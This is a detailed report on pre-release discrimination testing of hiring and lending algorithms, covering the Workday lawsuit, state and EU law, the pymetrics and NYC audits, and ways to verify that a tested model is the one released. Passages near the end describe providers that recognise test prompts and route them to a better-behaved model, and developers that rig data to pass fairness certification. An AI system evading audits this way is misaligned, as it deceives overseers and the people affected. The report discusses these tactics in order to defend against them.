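The leading private case over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley and three other job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them and people like them, including through disparate impact by race, age and disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026) that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let the applicants add claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. She held that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants, whether or not the employers using its tools were also liable. If other courts adopt that reasoning, vendors will have their own legal reason to test a tool before selling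 it.

The age claim has advanced furthest, but its legal basis is disputed. In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action. Workday argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants sue for disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have agreed in other cases, according to HR Dive. Lin ruled for the applicants, and on 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate.

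One of the plaintiffs suing Workday alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave, and reject people because of them. A pre-release test could check this by adding a year of leave to one of two otherwise identical CVs. The plaintiffs cannot see the data from Workday's own bias tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated them and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, 2026). A company cannot use privilege to withhold results that an independent tester has published, but it may be able to withhold results from a tester who works for its lawyers.

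### State laws

Colorado nearly required companies to look for discrimination before it happened. Its 2024 AI act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and required impact assessments. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May the state replaced the act with SB 26-189, which drops both requirements.

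The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions that affect them. From January 2027, companies that use automated tools in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters must notify the people affected. They must explain a bad result within 30 days, and the person can ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. Developers must describe their tools' known limitations and the kinds of data used to train them. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

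The new law is still useful to a tester. Developers must keep version identifiers and change logs for three years, which could help show whether the tested version is the one that rejected a given applicant. Developers and the companies that use their tools also remain liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, each for its share of the fault, and neither can shift its own liability to the other by contract. The law doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way.

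Other states put more weight on results. California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination case. A court can consider how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that explain how disparate impact works under state law, including for automated tools. New York City goes further in one respect by requiring bias audits of some hiring tools.

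### Limits on using protected data

To compare groups, a tester has to know or estimate who belongs to each. European data-protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not in this category, so a tester can compare men with women, or younger with older people, under the ordinary rules for personal data.

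The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets more organisations use sensitive data to test for bias. The original act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain biases. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission had proposed the lower standard of "necessary", but the Council and Parliament raised it. The law firm adds that the article permits this testing but does not require it.

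The original act suggests what strict necessity involves. A provider could use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, were not enough to detect and correct bias. The provider also had to keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them after correcting the bias. A firm would therefore struggle to justify using data on real people's ethnicity if invented applicants were enough to reveal a gap.

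Article 4a is written for providers and users of AI systems, so an outside tester such as an academic or journalist needs another legal basis, like explicit consent or the research exception. Alternatively, the provider can run the outsider's test on its own records and share only the totals for each group.

The same regulation postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes many hiring and credit-scoring tools. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The postponed duties include examining training and test data for bias. Until then, the main legal reason in Europe to test such a system for discrimination is the risk of losing a case under the equality directives.

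In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race for loans other than mortgages, with an exception for some self-tests, so testers often estimate race from surnames and addresses. The FTC now calls this method "dodgy" and quotes a criticism from a senator's letter that it has high error rates for racial minorities. That statement is poor evidence of how large the errors are, but testers should expect the other side to raise the same criticism in court. This is a good reason to report the method's error rate along with any racial gap the test finds.

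### Using race to test and using race to decide

A firm that finds a racial gap can get into legal trouble by fixing it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' exam because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit if it used them. The Supreme Court held that an employer can take race-based action to avoid such a lawsuit only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The exam results showed a large racial gap, but New Haven had no strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative.

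A pre-release test that covers all three steps of a disparate-impact claim can improve the firm's position by supplying the evidence that New Haven lacked. Testing before release can also help because nobody has yet won or lost anything under the rule, whereas the New Haven candidates had already studied for their exam and taken it. The Court said in *Ricci* that Title VII does not stop employers from considering, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

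Comparing pass rates by race changes nobody's result, so the legal risk lies in what the developer does next. If the developer stops penalizing anyone for career breaks, the same rule applies to all applicants, though the results by group influenced the choice of rule. Setting a pass mark of 70 for one race and 65 for another uses race to decide individual cases, and Title VII expressly forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

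The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that even race-neutral changes are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Read literally, this could cover choosing a model because its racial gap is smaller. The opinion cites a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito in support, which is not binding law. *Ricci* left open whether the Constitution allows race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability. A cautious developer would therefore record a race-neutral reason for each change, such as evidence that career breaks do not predict sales.

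Opponents of disparate-impact liability see *Ricci* as proof that the doctrine pushes employers towards racial balancing. They also argue that a gap often reflects differences in schooling or wealth that the firm did not create, and that almost any requirement affects some group more than another. The FTC's statement quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could find a job qualification from a real case with no disparate impact on any group, and had not had to pay. If she is right, few claims fail at the first step, and the outcome depends on the employer's justification. Opponents say this defence protects employers too little in practice, so cautious firms adjust their numbers instead.

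Supporters answer that intent is hard to prove and that neutral requirements can hide it. After years of segregating jobs by race, Duke Power introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, and the trial court still found no discriminatory intent. Supporters also want to remove barriers that serve no good purpose, regardless of intent. Free Press, an advocacy group that opposes the FTC's decision, points to persistent racial disparities in credit scores, which a lender can build into a model without intending harm.

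This argument is especially strong for software, because a model has no motive and its developers may not know which combination of variables produces a gap. A law that covers only intentional discrimination will therefore miss many of the disparities that a test can find. The opponents' worry about racial balancing is also stronger for software, because a developer can generate hundreds of versions and pick one based on its racial results. Requiring evidence that the chosen version predicts as well as the others would address that worry more easily than discouraging firms from measuring the gap.

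Some firms may already be measuring discrimination less. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), labour economists said fewer new clients had asked for broad discrimination audits in recent years. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, warned in the same article against changing practices too much, because decisions made now are unlikely to reach court before President Trump's term ends.

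## Getting access to an unreleased system

An outside tester usually needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased system. The developer may offer anything from a few documents to the full source code, and its choice limits which questions about discrimination the tester can answer. The retailer's CV-scoring program, discussed earlier, passed 60 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, largely because it penalised career breaks.

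### What each form of access can show

With documents alone, the tester can learn what the program is supposed to predict, which inputs it uses and what the vendor's own tests found. The manual might even mention the career-break penalty. But the tester can't check the vendor's figures or find a gap that the vendor missed. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, bought an audit of this kind from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA read the documentation for one assessment and discussed improvements with staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or run its models. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) reports that HireVue's press release nevertheless quoted ORCAA as finding that the software's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness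 and bias issues".

If the vendor lets the tester submit CVs and see the scores, the tester can measure the 18-point gap directly. The tester can also add a career break to one of two identical CVs and see how many points the score drops. Researchers call this black-box access, and Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least this much access. Their main reason is that the evidence comes from the system the company will release. Training data and code provide less certain evidence, because the same data can produce models that behave quite differently. Queries also expose few trade secrets, and the same test still works after the vendor rebuilds the model.

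Testers can miss discrimination if the vendor returns only the system's decisions and not its scores. A penalty that lowers a CV's score from 95 to 85 does not change the decision at a cut-off of 70, but it would lose the applicant an interview with an employer that sees only people who score above 90. For a language model, the equivalent of the score is the probability it assigns to each possible answer. A chatbot might answer "yes" for two applicants, but with a probability of 95 per cent for one and 55 per cent for the other.

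A score is often only one step in a decision. The vendor's software might discard CVs that it can't read, add information from elsewhere, or send applicants for different jobs to different models. To catch gaps between groups that arise in these steps, the tester has to submit raw applications to the full pipeline and see the final result. Even then, the tester won't know why the vendor penalises career breaks, or what recruiters do with the software's recommendations.

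Source code and training data can help explain why a hiring program penalizes career breaks. They might show that the vendor trained the program to imitate managers who rarely hired people with such breaks. The tester can also check whether the program uses sex as an input, and can retrain it without the penalty to see whether it still predicts job performance. The tester has to run the program as well as read its code.

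Companies may worry that testers will leak their code or data. One solution is a secure environment, a computer that the company controls and the tester uses remotely, from which the tester can take only the results. The tester can do everything described above if the environment holds the necessary files and has enough computing power. But the company could load a different version from the one it plans to release. A tester can guard against this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two versions, or by running the same test cases on both.

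*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that queries can miss failures and reveal little about their causes, so auditors should also be able to inspect a model's internal workings, retrain it and read the developer's internal test results. Cen and Alur agree that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions, but think that auditors often don't need access to everything. In discrimination testing, the access needed depends on what the tester wants to prove. Queries and a suitable file of applicants are enough to show a gap between groups. To show that an equally good alternative exists, the tester will usually have to retrain the model or persuade the developer to do so.

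### The pymetrics audit

The hiring company pymetrics gave outsiders unusually deep access in 2020. It asked job applicants to play twelve online games, which it said measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, it trained a model to pick out applicants who played like the employer's best staff. It claimed to release a model only if, when tested on data from past players, its impact ratio was at least 0.8 for both sex and race. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues checked that claim in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

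Pymetrics paid for the audit under a contract with Northeastern University, where the auditors worked. The price was $104,465, in three instalments. The auditors write in their summary that pymetrics paid everything up front, but the contract allowed the last instalment to arrive up to 30 days after the work ended. The auditors say they had received all the money by the time they delivered their findings.

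The two sides also agreed that the auditors would not question the four-fifths rule as a standard of fairness, question the choice of groups, or examine combinations of groups, such as Asian women. The auditors also left out the company's yearly checks on models already in use and whether the games predict job performance, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists.

Pymetrics gave the auditors internal manuals, source code and eight notebooks, the files in which its data scientists build and test models. One notebook was a blank template. Six were samples from recent work for employers, and pymetrics had picked five of those at random. The eighth, also from a completed job, was the only one that came with its training and test data. The auditors worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided, which didn't have enough memory for larger versions of some analyses.

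Wilson and colleagues found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and did not use demographic data to train the models. They then acted as a malicious employer and supplied skewed training data, such as data with too many white men, to try to get a biased model past the checks. Every attempt failed because the software either found no model that passed or produced one that met the four-fifths rule. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from skipping the check, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

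The auditors also examined how pymetrics handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, the company filled the gap with the median value across all players. Black players had more missing values than other groups, and the median was the least realistic of the seven methods the auditors compared. Yet when they retested one of the company's models with the gaps filled in other ways, its impact ratio barely changed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

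The auditors say they did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run. However, the work plan attached to the contract mentions training models on data from a group of only white men, so the company knew about at least one of the tests.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, object that pymetrics funded the audit and defined its scope. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the peer-reviewed version, had eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive. The company later advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues doubt that the paper would have appeared if the results had contradicted the company's claims. Ryan Carrier, who runs the audit-certification body ForHumanity, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022)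 that the reports from pymetrics and HireVue were not audits, given the lack of standards.

In the auditors' defence, they wrote the original report without pymetrics staff and published the contract, budget and non-compete agreement on their *Algorithm Audits* page. They also argue that if people trusted only unpaid audits, few researchers could afford to do them.

Later evidence suggests that the narrow scope was a bigger problem than the payment. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million real applications that pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But when each job was analysed separately, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data had ratios below 0.8 for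 Black applicants that were unlikely to be due to chance. Those positions received about 26 per cent of the applications from Black applicants.

The 2020 audit may still have been correct. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that pymetrics tested its models on a file with equal numbers of players from each racial group, but the people who apply for a particular job may play differently from those in the file. Some employers also asked for customised fairness checks, which the audit did not cover. Whatever the explanation, verifying a company's pre-release test does not verify that its models treat real applicants equally.

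### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor has to calculate how often members of each group are selected or score above the median, and the resulting impact ratios. The figures must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, which the pymetrics audit left out. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though the result might help someone sue under another law. The civil-liberties group NYCLU says the audits do not check whether a tool measures the abilities a job requires.

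To count as independent, auditors must not have helped use, develop or distribute the tool. They also can't work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

The audit normally has to use historical data, which are records from actual use of the tool. Cen and Alur explain that an auditor may use other test data, such as invented applicants, only if there are too few historical records for a statistically significant result. The published summary must then explain why and describe where the test data came from. A new tool has no historical data, so its first audit must use test data, but the rules give no guidance on how to choose them. The rules also forbid auditors to infer an applicant's missing race or sex, so auditors must leave out applicants who did not provide that information.

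Vendors can pool data from several employers for one audit. Bommasani and colleagues warn that pooling can hide disparities in individual jobs, as it did in the pymetrics records. The choice of cut-off can also hide a disparity. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), which covers pymetrics, counts everyone who scored at least 50 as selected. Pymetrics also had a "highly recommended" band, which typically started at 70. An employer that interviewed only applicants in that band could have a larger disparity than the audit reports.

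Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell from a missing report whether an employer is breaking the law, because some employers may not have used automated tools, and employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough to need an audit.

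For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people working under the law and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

The city has done little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,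 NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Keeping the tester independent

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the company pays before seeing the results. Brookings notes that academics with other income carried out the thorough pymetrics audit, while a consultancy that depends on paying clients carried out the limited HireVue one. Two cases prove little, but Young and colleagues cite reviews of drug trials which found that company-funded research tends to favour the sponsor, even when its methods are sound, partly because of which results get published and how researchers interpret them.

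Paying a university in advance, as a grant, removes the most direct pressure. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on companies, so that no company could choose a lenient one. The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a smaller step by barring auditors from reviewing the same large online platform for more than ten consecutive years. Brookings also suggests making auditors legally liable for negligent work, as financial auditors can be.

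Pymetrics chose which models the auditors would test by drawing its own sample, and the auditors had to trust that the sample was random. A tester could instead ask for a list of all the models and draw the sample itself, taking some from each type of job.

Confidentiality terms can prevent readers from judging an audit. HireVue put its audit report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Northeastern University's contract was much better because it protected the company's code, data and manuals but left the auditors free to publish their findings. It also required them to delete the data within 24 hours of the project's end, which protected the players' privacy but made the analysis hard to recheck. A company could keep a sealed copy of the data and model so that a second tester could recheck it.

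Companies also have legitimate reasons to see a report before publication, such as removing trade secrets or correcting errors. The pymetrics contract gave pymetrics 30 days to do this but did not let it edit the findings. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could start fixing the problem and have the report describe its efforts. That seems reasonable as long as the report also gives the original result. Bommasani and colleagues had a similar agreement that did not let pymetrics edit, restrict or veto their work. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and want lawmakers to consider giving researchers a legal right to access.

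### What official testing bodies cover

Governments can get access that independent testers can't, but the best-known bodies that test AI models before release mostly look for dangers other than discrimination. The UK AI Security Institute has tested several leading models before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, focuses on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

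Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework that covers fairness. Companies can run its software on their own systems, so using it does not by itself involve an outside tester. In 2025 the foundation behind it ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers.

Anyone who wants to test an unreleased model for discrimination usually has to negotiate access with the developer, or test a public version instead.

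### Terms to settle before testing

The tester should get the following terms in writing before starting:

- **Version:** The developer identifies the exact version under test and agrees to report any changes before release.
- **Access:** The tester knows how many cases they can submit, whether they will see scores or only decisions, and which steps of the pipeline the test includes.
- **Scope:** The tester chooses the models, groups and fairness measures. If the developer insists on excluding something, the report says so.
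- **Personal data:** The agreement says who supplies data on race, sex and other protected characteristics, who can see them, and when the tester must delete them.
- **Payment:** The developer pays on fixed dates, whatever the result, and the tester discloses any other business between them.
- **Publication:** The developer can check a draft for errors and listed trade secrets within a fixed period, but can't change or block the findings.
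- **Fixes:** If the developer changes the system in response to the test, the report gives the results from before and after.
- **Withdrawal:** If the developer ends the test early, the tester can say so and publish the results to date.

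## Testing a public version in place of the unreleased system

An outsider without permission to test an unreleased system can often test a closely related public one. Many companies build products on a language model that anyone can already query. Raman and colleagues cite Klarna's AI assistant, which uses OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's Copilot as examples. Other unreleased systems are new versions of a system that is still publicly available.

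Suppose the retailer plans to replace its CV-scoring program with a public language model that scores each CV from 0 to 100. A tester can send CVs to that model today, but the retailer will add its own instructions, filters and cut-off. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) warn in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that evaluating one model gives only a limited view of the system around it. Raman and colleagues write that researchers still know little about how a provider's choices affect the fairness of products that others build on its model.

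### What can differ between the public version and the product

The product may use a newer or older model than the one the tester can access. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) reviews paired tests of language models in hiring and finds that their results conflict even on which groups the models favour. If the company names its exact version and the provider still offers it, the tester can use that version. Otherwise the tester can try several neighbouring versions and see how much the gap between groups changes.

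The company may also have trained the model further. If the retailer trains it on managers' past decisions, the model may learn the managers' preferences. Training on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained a Llama model on examples of computer code and then detected a change in how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs. An outsider can't reproduce the company's training without its data, but can train an open model on similar data to see whether the gap grows or shrinks.

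Most products put a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions, before the user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) reports that six commercial models showed more bias in describing a demographic group when the group appeared in the system prompt than when it appeared in the user's message. Keita and colleagues found that casting the model as a senior HR expert instead of a regular recruiter widened the gap between men and women in some models and narrowed it in others. A tester can reproduce a system prompt only if the company publishes it or someone leaks it.

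Some products also look up documents and add them to the prompt. If the retailer's hiring guide praises "uninterrupted experience", the model may mark down people with career breaks, which would affect more women than men. A tester can write a plausible guide but rarely has the original.

Sampling settings control how random the model's choice of words is. Suppose a model would recommend a man for interview with a probability of 51 per cent and an otherwise identical woman with a probability of 49 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the usual setting for random sampling, the gap over many runs is two points. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always recommends the man and never the woman. If the probabilities were 90 and 60 per cent, a temperature of 0 would hide the 30-point gap, because the model would always recommend both. Zollo and co-authors also found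 that these settings matter, in an experiment described in a later section. Many providers let users set the temperature, so a tester who doesn't know the product's setting can try several.

Filters can block or replace an answer, and models sometimes refuse to give one. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) excluded GPT-4o from a hiring comparison because it refused 42 per cent of the time. If a product's prompt prevents those refusals, the product will score people whom the public version refused to score. Outside testers usually can't copy a company's filters, but they can count refusals by group. This is useful because a model that refuses one group more often already treats that group differently.

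Finally, the product uses a cut-off to turn a score into a decision. Suppose 80 per cent of men and 78 per cent of women score above 60, but only 20 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women score above 85. The impact ratio is 0.98 at the lower cut-off and 0.60 at the higher one. Differences in the cut-off are the easiest to handle, because a tester with the scores can calculate the ratio at every cut-off.

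### What a public version can and can't tell the tester

If the public version shows a gap, the tester has a reason to test the product and a specific hypothesis about it. For example, the tester might suspect that the retailer's system will take about five points off a CV with a career break, and can send the retailer the CVs needed to check this. The gap does not prove that the product discriminates, because further training may have removed it or the cut-off may make it irrelevant.

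If the public version shows no gap, the product may still have one, since any of the additions above could create it. The model provider's fairness tests have the same limit when a company cites them to defend its product. Results from the public version are stronger evidence about the product when the company has added or changed less. If the retailer adds only a published prompt and a known cut-off to a named version, the tester can come close to testing the product itself. But if it has retrained the model on private records, finding no gap in the public version is weak evidence that the product has none.

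A single figure would be misleading because the tester has to guess the prompt and settings. It is better to write down a set of plausible prompts, roles and settings before seeing any results, run the same cases through all of them, and report the smallest, middle and largest gaps.

Keita and colleagues did something like this with 2,484 CVs, asking five models to estimate each candidate's salary in each of two recruiter roles. The male version of a CV received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent, and the gap remained under 48 different specifications of the analysis. The male and female versions also differed in their descriptive wording, so the names and pronouns account for only part of the gap. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are far behind current ones, so the study is more useful for its method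 than for its figures.

If the gap runs in the same direction in every setting, the hypothesis no longer depends on guessing the right prompt. If the direction changes between settings, the tester needs the product's real prompt to know which direction applies. In either case, the product's gap may fall outside the range the tester measured, because the company may use a prompt the tester didn't think of.

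Even a wide set of prompts can miss important details of real applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions against bias worked in simple tests but failed when the prompts included realistic hiring context, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The set should therefore include full job advertisements and company descriptions as well as short questions.

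### Checking whether two versions behave alike

A tester who can get some answers from the product, perhaps through a demonstration or a limited launch, can check how closely the public version resembles it. The same check can show whether a company later replaced the version it let someone test.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin set out a method that needs only the text of the answers:

1. Choose a set of prompts and collect several answers to each from both versions, with the same settings.
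2. Choose a measure of similarity between two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same word fragment or character.
3. Calculate the average similarity within version A, add the average similarity within version B, and subtract twice the average similarity between A and B. The result is zero, apart from chance, if the two versions answer alike.
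4. Shuffle the answers between the two versions at random, many times, and recalculate the figure each time.
5. Conclude that the versions differ if the real figure is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, for example 95 per cent of them.

Suppose both versions answer either "interview" or "reject", and version A answers "interview" 80 per cent of the time and version B 60 per cent. The probability of a match is 0.68 for two answers from A, 0.52 for two from B, and 0.56 for one from each. The figure is then 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

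In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the method detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which customers query a model, in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the Llama models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies they tested, and its endpoints passed.

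A discrimination tester should adapt the method by using the test CVs as prompts and comparing the decisions for each group, because two versions can word their answers differently and still select the same people. Failing to find a difference does not prove that the versions match, since the test misses some real changes. It is safer to decide how large a change in the gap between the groups' selection rates would matter, and then collect enough answers to rule it out. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women per version and selection rates near 50 per cent, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about six percentage points. Using the same CVs for both versions usually reduces this margin.

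### Changes behind the interface

Providers often sell access to a fixed version of a model, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that they may still change the model or the software that runs it. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a way to detect such changes using few tokens. At a temperature of 0, most prompts always produce the same first word. The researchers look for the rare prompts on which two words are nearly tied and the answer varies between them, because even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie.

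Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The researchers chose inexpensive endpoints, so the rate may differ for leading models. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. The method reacts to changes of any kind, so an alarm is a reason to repeat the discrimination test but doesn't show that its result has changed.

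Testers who buy access through unofficial resellers run a greater risk of testing the wrong model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 24 endpoints from three resellers served the models they advertised, and 11 failed. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of questions correctly through Google's official service, but about 37 per cent through the resellers. Researchers had used such services in 187 papers.

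A dishonest provider could also switch to another model for only some requests, or recognise test prompts and send them to a better-behaved model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary use. In a hiring test, testers would submit realistic CVs over several days and avoid obvious pairs.

### Proving that the tested model is the released one

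Statistical checks can only suggest that two models are the same. A cooperating developer can offer stronger evidence, but a version identifier, such as those Colorado will soon require, is not enough because the developer decides what it refers to.

A cryptographic commitment ties the developer to one particular model. The developer combines the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with a random number and publishes a short code calculated from them. Nobody can recover the weights from the code, and the developer can't later pass off different weights as the ones used to calculate it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list a system that takes between 156 and 554 seconds to commit to models with 3 to 13 billion weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out that the developer needs to make the commitment only once and can reuse it in later audits.

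The developer can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. For instance, the developer could prove that the committed model's selection rates for men and women differ by less than five percentage points on the tester's file.

The developer must make the commitment before the tester reveals the file. Otherwise, the developer could overfit the test and still produce a valid proof. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that six of nine published schemes were at least partly open to developers who rig their training data to pass. They propose drawing new cases at random after the commitment. For a test of accuracy, they calculate that 10,000 cases are enough to keep the risk of a wrong verdict below one in 1,000 if a sampling error of two percentage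 points is allowed, and that an error of one point requires 40,000. Measuring a gap between two groups would need more cases, because each group supplies only part of the sample.

That many cases take a long time to prove for a language model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, and that checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 CVs would take about 45 days on one machine. The paper's own protocol takes milliseconds but relies on weaker assumptions than standard cryptography.

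The computing time needed is falling quickly. Xia and colleagues put zkLLM at about 2.5 tokens (word fragments) per second for a model with 13 billion weights. They list a system from the company Attestable that handles a much larger model, Gemma 4 31B, at 53 tokens per second on one H100, a newer chip than the one used for zkLLM. They caution that the figures come from different hardware and security settings.

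For simpler models, a developer can avoid proving every test case. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) starts from summary facts about the population, such as how far apart the groups' average incomes are and how much individuals vary. The developer uses these facts and the secret weights to calculate a limit on the gap between groups, then proves that the calculation is correct. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million weights. It covers any set of applicants that fits the summary facts, but the method works for basic yes-or-no classifiers and not for language models.

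None of this helps if the company uses a different model after the audit. In *OATH* (Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), the company commits to its model, and customers keep sealed records of their queries. An auditor later picks some of the queries, and the company must prove that the committed model answered them. Customers wait about 0.23 seconds longer, and the later proofs average 9.7 seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million weights.

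Secure hardware is an alternative to these proofs. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) load the model, the test code and the test data into a sealed part of a processor. The processor signs a statement that links fingerprints of all three to the result, and later signs each answer to a customer to show that it came from the same model. Neither side sees the other's files. The prototype ran a compressed Llama model at 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. At 1,000 tokens per CV, testing 10,000 CVs would cost $580 and take about two months on one machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer chips to cut the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary use. Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker.

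Both approaches cover only what the developer includes. Chauvin and colleagues recount that changes to the system prompt caused three incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025, and a commitment to the weights would have revealed none of them. The retailer should therefore also commit to its prompt, hiring guide, sampling settings, filters and cut-off. Committing to these files takes almost no work because they are small. But proving that the product used them for every applicant requires either a longer proof or secure hardware that runs the whole system.

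## Choosing the people, real or simulated, on whom the system is tested

A tester who can run a system still has to decide whom to test it on. This choice can change the result, because the same decision rule can pass a discrimination test in one town and fail it in another.

Suppose a lender approves 75 per cent of applicants with high credit scores and 25 per cent of those with low scores, regardless of group.

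| | High scores, group A | High scores, group B | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town one | 80% | 40% | 65% | 45% | 0.69 |
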